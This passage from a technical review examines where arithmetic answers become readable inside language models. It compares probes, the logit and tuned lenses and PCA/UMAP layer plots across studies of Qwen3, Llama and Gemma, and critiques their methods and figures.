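for which the model wrote 1315289000060. Its first mistake is in the millions column. The digits there are 7, 9 and 2, so the raw sum is 18. The parts of the three numbers to the right of that column add up to 899,060, which makes the potential about 0.90 and the carry 0. The digit should be 8, but the model wrote 9, as it would have with a carry of 1.

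Errors like this are typical. On the fifth digit, 93 per cent of the model's errors were off by exactly one, and across all digits the error rate rose sharply where the potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model estimates the potential with random noise and then rounds down. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 fits the error rates fairly well ($R^2 = 0.80$).

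### The jump at layer 24

To compare layers, Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe for each layer and label, using the states for all digit positions together. Accuracy stayed near chance through layer 23 for the raw sum (modulo 10), the correct digit and the digit the model writes, then jumped for all three at layer 24. The error for the carry potential fell at the same layer, where the clusters in their UMAP plots also change shape. Accuracy for the input carry fluctuated in the middle layers before it settled and peaked with the rest.

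They also probed the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately for the input carry. Accuracy rose in sharper steps for the attention outputs, and the feed-forward outputs mostly followed. This suggests that attention brings in much of the carry information from other positions, rather than later layers only making information already at that position easier to read.

At the final layer, they fitted logistic regressions to the states for the fifth digit, with a separate balanced dataset for each label:

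| Label | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% | 10% |
| Raw sum, modulo 10 | 98.6% | 10% |
| Input carry | 96.8% | 33% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% | 10% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% | 33% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% | 50% |

The unembedding recovers the first label perfectly, so the missing 1.2 points must come from fitting the probe. If a probe needed both the raw sum and the carry, and their errors were independent, the second and third figures imply that it would be right 95.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the fourth figure. The match is only suggestive because each figure comes from a different dataset.

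A probe can also recover some digits that the model gets wrong. When the researchers replaced the model's digits with those predicted by a probe, a small neural network trained on the final layer, accuracy on the same test data rose from 86.3 to 89.1 per cent. This modest gain means the final state sometimes contains enough information to identify the correct digit when the unembedding produces a wrong one.

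### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A trained probe can learn its own way of reading a state, which the model may never use. The logit lens avoids this by training nothing. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. It applies the model's own last step to an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(h^{(l)}\big) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the model's real output is the same expression with the sum of their contributions added to $h^{(l)}$. The lens sets that sum to zero. In GPT-2, the lens often produced a fairly good guess at the next token from the middle layers, and later layers refined it.

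The method depends on earlier layers storing a token along the same direction as the last layer does. *interpreting GPT* notes that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without changing its computation, and the lens would then produce nonsense. The post describes this as probably rare, because each layer adds to its input and can easily leave it in the same coordinates. The states may also contain information that token scores can't show, according to the post.

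Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found models on which the lens does badly. In the language model BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top-ranked token was often the one the model had just received, in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. They proposed to correct each layer first:

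$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l\big(h^{(l)}\big) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for what the remaining layers contribute on average, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Both start out changing nothing, and training then brings the lens's probabilities closer to the model's own output:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{lens}}\big)\Big]$$

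The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The lens is trained to match the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't have. This lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did in every model family tested.

But a lens that matches the final output can miss the steps leading to it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts that involve unstated intermediate steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that it may hide those steps. For a sum, a tuned lens might show the total without showing a carry.

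Both addition studies used the plain logit lens. Yan ran 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers with three-digit totals and noted the first layer at which the correct token ranked top. This always happened between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 (45.4 per cent of the sums), though a later passage in Yan's paper puts the peak at layer 28. Wen and colleagues compared the lens with linear probes on Qwen3-4B. The probes worked from layer 24, but the lens recovered little until layer 30, then quickly caught up.

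Neither paper includes the final normalisation in its description of the lens, but the normalisation's learned constants can change which token ranks first. Suppose the state is $(2, 1.5)$, token A's score is the first coordinate, token B's score is the second, and the constants are 0.5 and 1. A ranks first without the constants, by 2 to 1.5, but B ranks first once they are applied, by 1.5 to 1. The example leaves out the normalisation's division because it scales both scores equally. If the code matches the descriptions, some of the delay could come from this omission, and rerunning the lens with the normalisation would be easy.

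### Is the answer already there?

Wen and colleagues conclude that between layers 24 and 29 the model has computed the digit but stores it in a form that the unembedding can't read until the last layers rotate it. Yang and colleagues found the same order in classification, with separability before alignment. Wen and colleagues go further and say the gap proves that the earlier representation is orthogonal to the vocabulary directions, or unaligned with them.

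A low score on the logit lens doesn't prove that, because the probe chooses among only ten digits, while the lens succeeds only if the correct digit outscores every other token in the vocabulary. If the correct digit at layer 26 scored 5 higher than any other digit, but some common word scored 8 higher still because later layers hadn't yet removed a constant offset, the lens would be wrong every time even though the digits were already aligned. Ranking only the ten digits would reveal this.

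*Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of addition with filler tokens in DeepSeek V3, ranks only whole numbers. On the problems the model got right, the logit lens found the sum in 88.5 per cent of cases at its best layer and position. The paper compares this with the Jacobian lens, a newer method that replaces the remaining layers with a matrix approximating how a small change in the state would affect the output. That lens found the sum in 88.1 per cent of cases at the same place, so here at least, the logit lens wasn't missing much. But this was at layer 59, close to the output, where the two lenses are nearly identical by construction. There could still be a gap between them at earlier layers, like the one in Qwen3-4B.

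The other possibility is that the trained probe does part of the work. Suppose the state at layer 26 holds the last digit of the raw sum, $r$, and the carry, $c$, side by side, and the model hasn't added them yet. A linear probe can form $t = r + c$, since this is a weighted sum, and give each digit $s$ the score

$$s\,t - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

which is highest for the digit closest to $t$. This gives the correct digit whenever $r + c$ is at most 9. It fails only for 9 + 1, 8 + 2 and 9 + 2, which are 3 of the 30 combinations, so the probe would be right 90 per cent of the time without any answer in the state. (The figure is the same for random sums, in which a carry of 1 is four times as common as either 0 or 2.)

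The paper's text gives the accuracy of the linear probes on layers 24 to 29 as above 90 per cent, but a figure caption gives it as above 80 per cent. Neither number is precise enough to rule out a probe that does the last step of the addition itself. The neural-network probes in the main sweep, which had hidden layers of 512 and 128 units, can't rule this out either, because they can learn all 30 combinations. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the hidden layer of a part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Much smaller networks may therefore be enough here too.

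A linear probe's accuracy on each of the 30 combinations of raw sum $r$ and carry $c$ can distinguish the two cases. If the model has already stored the answer digit, the probe should do about equally well on all 30. If the model has only the raw sum and carry side by side, the probe has to do the adding, and it must get some combinations wrong however much data it has. Its score for digit $s$ then has the form $u_s(r) + v_s(c)$. For each $r$, the correct digits with carries 0 and 1 are $r$ and $r+1$ (with 10 counting as 0). Swapping these two digits for every $r$ leaves the total of the 20 scores unchanged, because the same terms are added in a different order. But if the probe were right every time, each correct digit would outscore its replacement and the swap would lower the total, so the probe can't be right on all 20.

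Researchers could also withhold some combinations from the probe's training data. The digit 3 can come from 3 + 0, 2 + 1 or 1 + 2. A probe trained only on the first two should still identify the answer to 1 + 2 as 3 if the state contains a 3.

The same worry applies more simply to Yan's sums, because $a + b$ is a weighted sum of the two operands. If the state held both numbers precisely enough, a linear probe could add them and use the score above to choose among 500 to 509. The sum becomes readable around layer 16, about when attention delivers the operands. But the encoding would have to keep the total error below half a unit on numbers in the hundreds.

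Another of Yan's experiments is evidence against this explanation, at least for some layer. A probe trained to find the hundreds digit of sums also worked on products and differences, which it couldn't do by adding the operands. Yan reports its accuracy inconsistently, with a peak above 80 per cent for multiplication and 60 to 70 per cent for subtraction in the results, but both near 90 per cent, with subtraction higher, in the discussion. All these figures are far above chance, so at its best layer the probe probably reads a result. Yan doesn't say which layer that is, and if it is layer 28, the explanation could still hold for the layers just after 16.

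The strongest evidence for Wen and colleagues' reading is that their probes fail through layer 23. The probes' ability is the same at every layer, so it can't explain a sudden rise in accuracy. Something in the state must change at layer 24, but it could be that a raw sum and a carry appear there and the model adds them a few layers later.

Controls would narrow this down. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) trained regression probes to read numbers from a sequence and compared them with control probes, which did much worse at every layer. Neither addition study reports a comparable baseline other than chance.

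A tuned lens would also help, but only if it were trained on ordinary prose. If it were trained on sums, $A_l$ and $b_l$ could rank the ten digits in any way a linear probe can, so the lens could learn the same shortcut. A lens trained on ordinary prose is unlikely to learn to add a carry, so Wen and colleagues' case would be much stronger if it could read the digits at layers 24 to 29. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might store digits in sums differently from words in prose.

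### Layer 19 of 32, layer 24 of 36

| | Yan | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, 32 layers | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers |
| Problem | two numbers, three-digit total | three 10-digit numbers |
| What the next token holds | the whole sum | one digit |
| Trained probe reads the answer | by layers 17 to 19 (53 to 59% of the depth) | from layer 24 (67%) |
| Logit lens reads the answer | layers 23 to 31, most often 30 (94%) | from layer 30 (83%) |

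Relative to the model's depth, a probe can read the answer earlier in the Llama model than in Qwen3-4B, but the logit lens can read it only later. The gap between the two methods is about 11 layers in the Llama model and 6 in Qwen3-4B. The probe succeeds before the logit lens in both models, but the relative depths differ, so no fixed fraction of the depth marks an "arithmetic layer".

The tokenisers alone could produce much of the difference. The Llama model has to pick a single token from hundreds of possible sums at one position. Qwen3-4B needs only one digit at a time, but for each one it has to find the right three digits among the 30 in the prompt and estimate a carry from the columns to their right. It also starts each step from the state for the digit it has just written. A late jump could mean that locating the right column takes many layers, even if adding three digits takes few.

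Problem length is a confound here. Wen and colleagues describe the same three phases for sums of three and four numbers, so adding a fourth number doesn't seem to move the jump much. They don't report how the number of digits affects it. Their curves also pool all digit positions, and the first digit of a total may become readable at a different layer from the eighth.

The standards for the probes also differ. Yan's sum probe chose among ten neighbouring totals, and Yan counted a feature as clearly represented only when accuracy was near 100 per cent. The correct digit does not meet that standard even at the final layer of Qwen3-4B, where accuracy is 94.9 per cent. The form of the probe matters too. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a logistic probe read the answer well from arithmetic states, but a linear probe did poorly on the same kind of states.

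Yan's list of tested models also includes Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the Qwen3-4B model that Wen and colleagues used, but the charts in the appendix cover only Mistral-7B. Running Yan's short sums through Qwen3-4B, with the same linear probe on the first digit, would show how much the jump at layer 24 depends on the length of the problem, since the model and tokeniser would stay the same.

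## How the label, the token position and the prompt change the arithmetic result

The addition studies by Yan and by Wen and colleagues differ in too many ways to show what changes the layer where an answer becomes readable. Other studies have varied the label, the probe, the prompt or the token position while keeping more of the other conditions the same.

### Three labels for one hidden state

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model writes one digit at a time, so its state at "=" directly produces only the hundreds digit. They trained probes on this state at every layer to predict the hundreds digit the model writes, the correct hundreds digit, and whether the two match.

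The model gets only about 1 per cent of these sums wrong, so in a random sample its digit and the correct digit would almost always match. To separate the two labels, Sun and colleagues chose 800 sums, about half of which the model gets wrong. The best probes for the model's own digit improved with depth and levelled off at about 92 per cent accuracy in the last four or five layers. The best probes for the correct digit followed a similar curve and also passed 90 per cent. Probes for whether the two digits match started near chance, at 50 per cent, and most ended above 90 per cent.

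For these sums, the peak hardly moves whether the label is the correct digit or the digit the model writes. But if a state held only the digit the model is about to write, a probe could find the correct digit only about half the time. To score above 90 per cent overall, a probe must be right on more than 80 per cent of the sums the model gets wrong, even if it gets all the others right. The late states therefore contain information about the correct digit that the model doesn't use.

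Probe accuracy differs more between the two labels when the model writes freely. Sun and colleagues applied probes trained on plain sums to the additions in the model's own worked solutions to word problems. At its best layer, a logistic probe identified the model's digit 87 per cent of the time and the correct digit 64 per cent of the time.

The probes might have added the operands themselves. To check, the researchers trained small neural networks on the states at layer 5, and these could already read each digit of both operands with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers reasoned that if the probes were doing the addition, the total should be readable at layer 5 too, but it became readable only much deeper. This doesn't rule out addition by the probes, because a probe needs far more examples to learn addition with carries than to recognise one digit, and these probes had only 560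 training sums. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the total that the state already contains.

### Why a straight line misses the digits

One probe did poorly at every layer. Sun and colleagues call it the linear probe, but it is a regression that predicts the digit as a single number and rounds the result. The logistic probe is also linear, but it scores each of the ten digits separately. It did well, as did a small neural network and a circular probe, which projects the state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

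$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat y = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

This pattern makes sense if the states for the ten digits lie around a circle, 36° apart. The hundreds digit here runs from 2 to 9, because two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200. With equally many examples of each digit and no noise at all, the best regression on the circle's two coordinates gives these predictions:

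| Correct digit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Rounded | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only half of them are right, and noise would make things worse. The regression measures position along one direction, and 2 and 4 have the same position along the direction that fits best. A logistic probe has no such trouble. For a state at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1, it can give digit $i$ the score

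$$\cos(\theta - 36^\circ i) = \cos(36^\circ i)\cos\theta + \sin(36^\circ i)\sin\theta$$

which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates and is highest for the correct digit.

The logistic probe would also succeed with many other arrangements of the digits. The circular probe is better evidence for a circle because it uses only two directions and still matches the more flexible probes.

A circle suits decimal digits because addition becomes rotation. Adding 5 turns the point by 180°, and a point that passes 9 returns to 0, so 8 + 5 lands on 3. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds similar repeating structure even in the embeddings, before any layer has run. Linear probes on Llama-3-8B's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 recovered the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, but did no better than chance for division by 7. These findings don't establish that the model adds by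 rotation, because that would require an intervention.

### One token for the total, or one for each digit

The tokeniser determines how much of the answer a probe is likely to find in one state. PyTorch's documentation page *TikTokenTokenizer* gives the Llama 3 tokeniser's pattern, which cuts a run of digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) says that newer Llama models have a token for every number of one to three digits. So 999 is a single token, but 1000 becomes "100" and "0". The pattern also separates a number from the space before it, so "23 + 45 =" has four tokens only when written without spaces.

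Qwen and Gemma tokenize each digit separately, according to the counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports the same for Qwen2.5, as do Wen and colleagues for Qwen3-4B.

| | Llama 3 | Qwen3 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in "345+254=" | 4 | 8 |
| Next token | "599" | "5" |
| Possible next tokens for totals below 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 10 |
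| Accuracy of guessing | about 0.1% | about 10% |

Probe accuracies for single digits and whole totals aren't comparable. If a probe reads each digit of a three-digit total correctly 79 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole total correctly from the same state only about half the time. Training a probe on whole totals also takes far more data. Sun and colleagues had about 70 training sums for each hundreds digit, and having as many for each of 1,000 totals would take 70,000 sums.

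Qwen2.5 has a separate token for the space before a number. If there is a space between "=" and the answer, the model predicts the first digit from the state at the space, so a researcher who reads the state at "=" is one token early.

When a model writes one digit at a time, it has to write the first digit before any of the digits that might carry into it. For example, 345 + 254 is 599, but 345 + 255 is 600, so changing the last digit of an operand by 1 can change the first digit of the answer. In random sums, the last two digits carry into the hundreds about half the time, so a model that ignored carries would get about half of the hundreds digits wrong.

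Using the tens digits as well would fix most of these errors. The units digits affect the hundreds digit of the answer only when the tens digits add up to 9, which happens in 10 per cent of sums, and the units then carry 45 per cent of the time. A model that used only the hundreds and tens would therefore still be wrong on about 4.5 per cent of sums. Gemma was wrong on 1.04 per cent of the roughly 320,000 sums in Sun and colleagues' full set, so it must usually use the units too. All but one of its 3,329 errors had a wrong hundreds digit, while only 16 per cent had a wrong units digit. Missed carries could produce much of this pattern, though other mistakes could too.

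The units digit of a sum doesn't depend on a carry, so it should be easier to find. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, probed Qwen models on long sums and found that probe accuracy rose above chance for one digit of the running total after another in successively deeper layers, starting with the units. The layer where the answer appears can therefore depend on which digit the probe predicts, even when the model, prompt and token are fixed.

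The tokeniser may also influence how a model represents numbers. *Convergent Evolution* compares two tokenisers in models trained on six-digit addition. The model learned the repeating structure for 2, 5 and 10 when each number became two three-digit tokens, but learned none of this structure when most numbers were single tokens. One possible reason is that there are about a million six-digit numbers, so each would be rare in training. Another is that a model with two tokens per number has to work out the last three digits of the total separately, which is arithmetic with remainders.

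### Symbols, code and word problems

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) kept the tokeniser fixed and changed the form of the prompt. The researchers wrote addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems as symbols, Python code and short word problems. The three Llama models they tested all produce the answer as a single token. For each model and form, they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the answers for all four operations.

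They define the onset as the first layer where a probe gets more than half of the test answers right. In each model it was the same layer for all three forms:

| Model | Onset | Peak layer | Peak accuracy: symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | 14 | 15 | 73.3% | 78.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | 18 | 26 or 27 | 89.1% | 96.4% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | 19 | 29 | 92.4% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

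The agreement between forms is striking because information about the operands probably reaches the last token by different routes. Mamidanna and colleagues' pruned model, which moves this information to the last token in only two layers, did well on direct sums but failed on tasks that require interpreting context. A word problem seems to need more preparation in the earlier layers, but the answer appears no later than it does for a bare sum.

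The agreement doesn't hold across models. If the numbering starts at 0, the onset comes after 63 per cent of the layers in the largest model, 68 per cent in the middle one and 94 per cent in the smallest. Part of the difference may come from the 50 per cent threshold, which is high for the smallest model, whose probes never pass 78 per cent.

The peaks are less informative than the onsets. Naganna and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, so any shortfall of a probe at the final layer comes from fitting the probe. The probes for symbols in Llama-3-8B had about 7,500 training prompts for 990 different answers, or about eight examples per answer. A peak at layer 29 may therefore reflect what is easy to fit more than where the answers are most separable.

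Filtering also leaves the three forms with different sets of problems. Llama-3-8B solved 97 per cent of the multiplications as code but only 65 per cent as word problems, so the code set contains more multiplications, including some that the model gets wrong in words. These differences could raise or lower the peak accuracies. If anything, they make the identical onsets more convincing.

To look for a mechanism shared by all three forms, Naganna and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons from layer 16 on by their effect on the answer and kept those that ranked highly in every form. They then took problems that the model solves as code but not as symbols, and copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost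 none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in shared neurons rather than from separate machinery for each form. But the correct answer is the same in both runs, so the copied activity may have carried that answer into the failed run. The result is therefore good evidence that these neurons represent answers similarly in both forms, but weaker evidence about why the failed run went wrong.

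### Asking the model to ignore the sum

In an older experiment, the prompt did change how readable the total was. Chen and colleagues studied Qwen-72B, an 80-layer model from 2023, on sums with many terms. They trained small neural networks at the plus signs and the equals sign to pick the running total from ten possibilities. Accuracy peaked around the tenth layer, fell almost to zero and rose again in later layers.

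Chen and colleagues then placed an instruction before the formula telling the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple". The best accuracy in the first ten layers stayed the same, but accuracy in the later layers fell considerably. They concluded that the early layers compute the value of a formula whatever the task, and that later layers compute it again if the task requires it.

A simpler explanation for the early result is that the probe adds the numbers itself. It would then do equally well with or without an instruction to ignore the formula, because the instruction doesn't change the numbers. The probes were networks with a few hundred hidden units and only ten totals to choose from, so they could have learned to do this. The decline in the later layers, however, shows that what a probe can read there depends on what the model has been told to do. The results of a layer sweep for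 "23 + 45 =" may therefore not hold for the same characters in a prompt that doesn't ask for the total.

In the same model, the position of the token decides whether an early or a late layer is best. These are the highest accuracies for the running total:

| | Second plus | Third plus | Fourth plus | Fifth plus | Equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten layers | 92% | 92% | 92% | 87% | 75% |
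| Later layers | 100% | 99% | 74% | 62% | 37% |

A later layer gives the best reading at the second plus sign, but the first ten layers do better by 38 points at the equals sign. The result also depends on the type of probe. When Chen and colleagues used linear probes to predict each digit separately, accuracy fell to nearly zero between layers 50 and 65, while neural network probes improved sharply in the later layers. A researcher using only linear probes would have concluded that the total disappears between layers 50 and 65.

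### A step at token 27 and a number at token 57

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B*, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used sequences of 29 comma-separated numbers. The steps from one number to the next look random at first, then repeat in the same order. To predict the thirtieth number, the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number.

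Linear regressions were trained as probes at two tokens. Token 27 is an early number, and its probe predicted the step from the previous number, such as −8 if 409 follows 417. The step became readable after layer 7, with an $R^2$ above 0.8, and became only slightly less readable over the first 16 layers. Token 57 is the last number, and its probe predicted that number itself. The number was readable early on and gradually became less readable after layer 8.

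The two curves differ because the embedding of token 57 already contains the last number, while the step at token 27 depends on two numbers, so attention first has to bring in the earlier one. Rizwan and colleagues similarly found that the current token is easiest to identify in the earliest layers. Probes for the step failed when Chowdhury and colleagues trained them at token 57, which suggests that the model keeps the step at the token where it first computed it. The opposite control, finding the last number from token 27, could hardly succeed because token 27 comes before that number.

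The fading is hard to measure with this method. Each regression had 4,500 training sequences and 4,096 coefficients to fit, so it must have fitted a great deal of noise. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the squared error on new sequences is larger than that of the best possible linear readout by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{4096}{4500 - 4096 - 1} \approx 11$$

A layer whose best readout leaves 1 per cent of the variance unexplained would then score an $R^2$ of about 0.89, and a layer that leaves 2 per cent would score 0.78. The visible decline could therefore come from a very small increase in unexplained variance. A penalty on large weights, or ten times as many sequences, would give a more reliable curve.

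The model produces its answer at the comma after the last number, not at either of these tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues copied states from one sequence into another and found that, from about layer 14 onwards, the final comma draws on the step at token 27. A sweep at the comma alone would miss the layers where the model works out that step.

### Every token of a written calculation

When a model writes out its working, the token at which a value becomes readable can matter more than the layer. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for every layer and token of problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and of the models' written solutions. They concluded in the April 2025 version that models solve one-step parts such as B before they start writing, and leave longer calculations for the written steps.

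In 2026 the same group reversed the first half of this conclusion in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning. These are the best accuracies that any layer and token reached before the written steps began, in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Value | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| One step needed (B in the example) | 99.7% | 50.5% |
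| Two steps needed (A in the example) | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| One step, but irrelevant to the question | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The most likely reason is that the 2026 version has a stricter test, in which no expression appears in both the training and the test problems. Without this rule, a probe could identify an expression and output its memorised value, even if the model had never computed it. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single digits have a single-digit result, so each would appear about 90 times in 10,000 training problems.

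The change also affects the last row. In the 2025 version, Kudo and colleagues took the 99.1 per cent to mean that the model solves every equation, whether or not it needs the result. In 2026 they suggested that it may skip equations whose results it doesn't need.

Even under the stricter test, 50.5 per cent is well above guessing, so the states contain some information about B before the model starts writing. The probes passed 90 per cent only within the written steps, a few tokens before the model wrote the value. This held for every value the model had to calculate to reach the final answer, in problems of one, two and three steps. The probes could read a value that the problem states outright, such as B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2", before the model started writing. Kudo and colleagues took the best layer at each token, so no other layer would have raised the figures at the earlier tokens.

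Their interventions support the same conclusion. In the 2026 version, they replaced states from one problem with states from another and forced the model to keep the rest of the written text. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing states in the written steps often changed the final answer, especially near the end, but replacing states in the problem statement had little effect. In the 2025 version, replacing states in the problem statement changed the final answer every time when the model could write its own steps, but never when it had to keep the original ones.

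## What two-dimensional plots of each layer show and hide

Many layer sweeps are published as a row of scatter plots, one per layer, with a dot for each prompt coloured by its answer. If the colours form separate groups, the states at that layer differ by answer in a way that is visible in two dimensions. Overlapping colours don't show that the answer is missing, because it may lie in one of the thousands of directions the plot leaves out.

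### Making a row of panels

Suppose a researcher has 500 prompts like "23 + 45 =" and a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. At each layer, the states at "=" form a table with 500 rows and 4,096 columns. The researcher subtracts each column's average $\mu$, which centres the cloud of states on the origin. The top two principal components, $u_1$ and $u_2$, then serve as axes, and state $h_i$ becomes a dot at

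$$\big(u_1 \cdot (h_i - \mu),\;\; u_2 \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big)$$

and the share of the variance that the plot shows is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th component. The colours come last. PCA doesn't use the answers, so the groups can't come from memorised labels, as they can with a badly tested probe.

UMAP doesn't use the answers either, at least in its standard form. It finds a set number of nearest neighbours for every state in the full space, then moves the dots around a plane until neighbours lie close together and other states mostly don't. Its axes have no meaning and no share of variance to report. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) uses UMAP to look for clusters but switches to PCA to study shapes, because UMAP doesn't meaningfully preserve them.

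Each layer has its own $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the axes can change from one panel to the next without any label on the figure to show it. Suppose the wording of the prompt has a variance of 10 at one layer and the first operand has a variance of 9. If the operand's variance rises to 11 at the next layer, the two axes swap and the picture turns by 90 degrees, although little has changed in the model. The sign of each axis is also arbitrary, since $-u_1$ is as valid as $u_1$, so a group that jumps from left to right may not have moved. The share of variance shown can also rise or fall between panels without being labeled.

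The scale usually changes as well, because plotting software stretches every cloud to fill its panel. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) plotted true and false statements at four layers of LLaMA-2-13B. For statements about translations, the axes run from about −1 to 1 at layer 3 and from about −10 to 20 at layer 15. So two clouds that look equally wide on the page can differ in width by a factor of ten or more. We can learn little about the answers from this growth, because the states get longer. In GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, Ning and colleagues found that the states' average length rises through the layers, jumps in the last block and drops after the final normalisation.

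A researcher can instead fit one PCA to all the layers and keep the axis limits fixed. When Ning and colleagues plotted all layers together, they first scaled every state to length 1, because otherwise the long states of the later layers dominated the plots. They also left out the first token of each text, whose states are exceptionally long in the middle layers. The resulting plots mostly show a steady progression from layer to layer, because states in the pooled data differ greatly with depth. Centring each layer separately before the joint fit would be better for comparing answers. Shared axes can still miss an answer that lies along one direction at layer 15 and another at layer 25, so it makes sense to also publish plots fitted separately to each layer.

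### Results 4 and 7 at layer 13

An informal essay on the blog Percisely plots the top two components at layer 13 of 32 in LLaMA-7b. Arithmetic problems with the result 4 or 7 group by operation rather than by result, while true and false translations separate. The two components account for 56 per cent of the variance for arithmetic and 24 per cent for translation.

At this layer, the operation accounts for more of the variation in the plot than the result does. The layer could still contain the result, because the plot leaves out 44 per cent of the variance, and the imaginary layer A in the section on measures held its whole answer in less than 1 per cent of the variance.

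The share of variance a plot captures is a poor guide to whether it separates a particular label. The arithmetic plot captures more than twice the share that the translation plot does, but only the translation plot separates its label. A high share may just mean that the prompts differ from each other in few ways, which is plausible for short sums.

Plotting layer 13 probably favours the translations. In newer Llama models with 32 layers, probes could tell whether simple factual statements were true from about layer 8, but could read the answers to sums only from about layers 16 to 19. LLaMA-7b is older and may differ, but if it is similar, layer 13 is late enough for probes to detect truth but too early for them to read the answer to a sum. The same plot at layers 16 to 25 would be a fairer test.

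A more sensitive plot is also possible when there are only two results. The researcher averages the states for 4 and for 7 over half of the prompts, uses the difference between the averages as the horizontal axis, and plots the states from the other half along it. Each operation should be equally common for both results, or the axis will partly measure the operation. If 4 and 7 separate on this axis, layer 13 has information about the result that the two largest components don't show.

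### Why the true and false statements separate

Marks and Tegmark's earlier plots include translations too, such as the false statement that the Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements separate clearly in the top two components. But the researchers built each dataset with one template and one topic so that little else would vary. For comparisons such as "fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one", they used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because the size of the numbers dominated the top components when they included smaller ones.

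More varied data can hide the same label. On the interactive page for their paper, Marks and Tegmark plot claims about companies written in three templates, and the top two components mostly distinguish the templates. To make truth visible in varied datasets, they reuse the two components found for simple statements about cities. The operations in the Percisely plot may have the same effect as these templates. A plot of additions alone, or one that uses components fitted to additions alone, might separate the results.

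Other small decisions also affect what appears:

- **Centring.** Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset separately, since two datasets plotted together would otherwise sit apart whatever their labels. Centring additions and subtractions separately would likewise remove the average difference between the operations, and probably much of the grouping in the Percisely plot.
- **Token.** They read the state at the full stop. At the last word, the top components sometimes showed the word itself, with a cluster for statements ending in "China" whether they were true or false.
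- **Number of dimensions.** In LLaMA-13B, statements of the form "x is smaller than y" look poorly separated in two dimensions but better in three.

Their sweep across layers also shows that plotting different kinds of statements together can hide the separation between true and false. At layer 6 of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction, and the negated statements separate in the opposite direction. If a plot of that layer included both kinds and coloured them only by truth, the colours would overlap even though each kind separates well by itself. The two directions then become perpendicular, and by layer 15 they roughly agree. This fits the results of Poulis and colleagues, whose probes reversed on negated facts in early layers.

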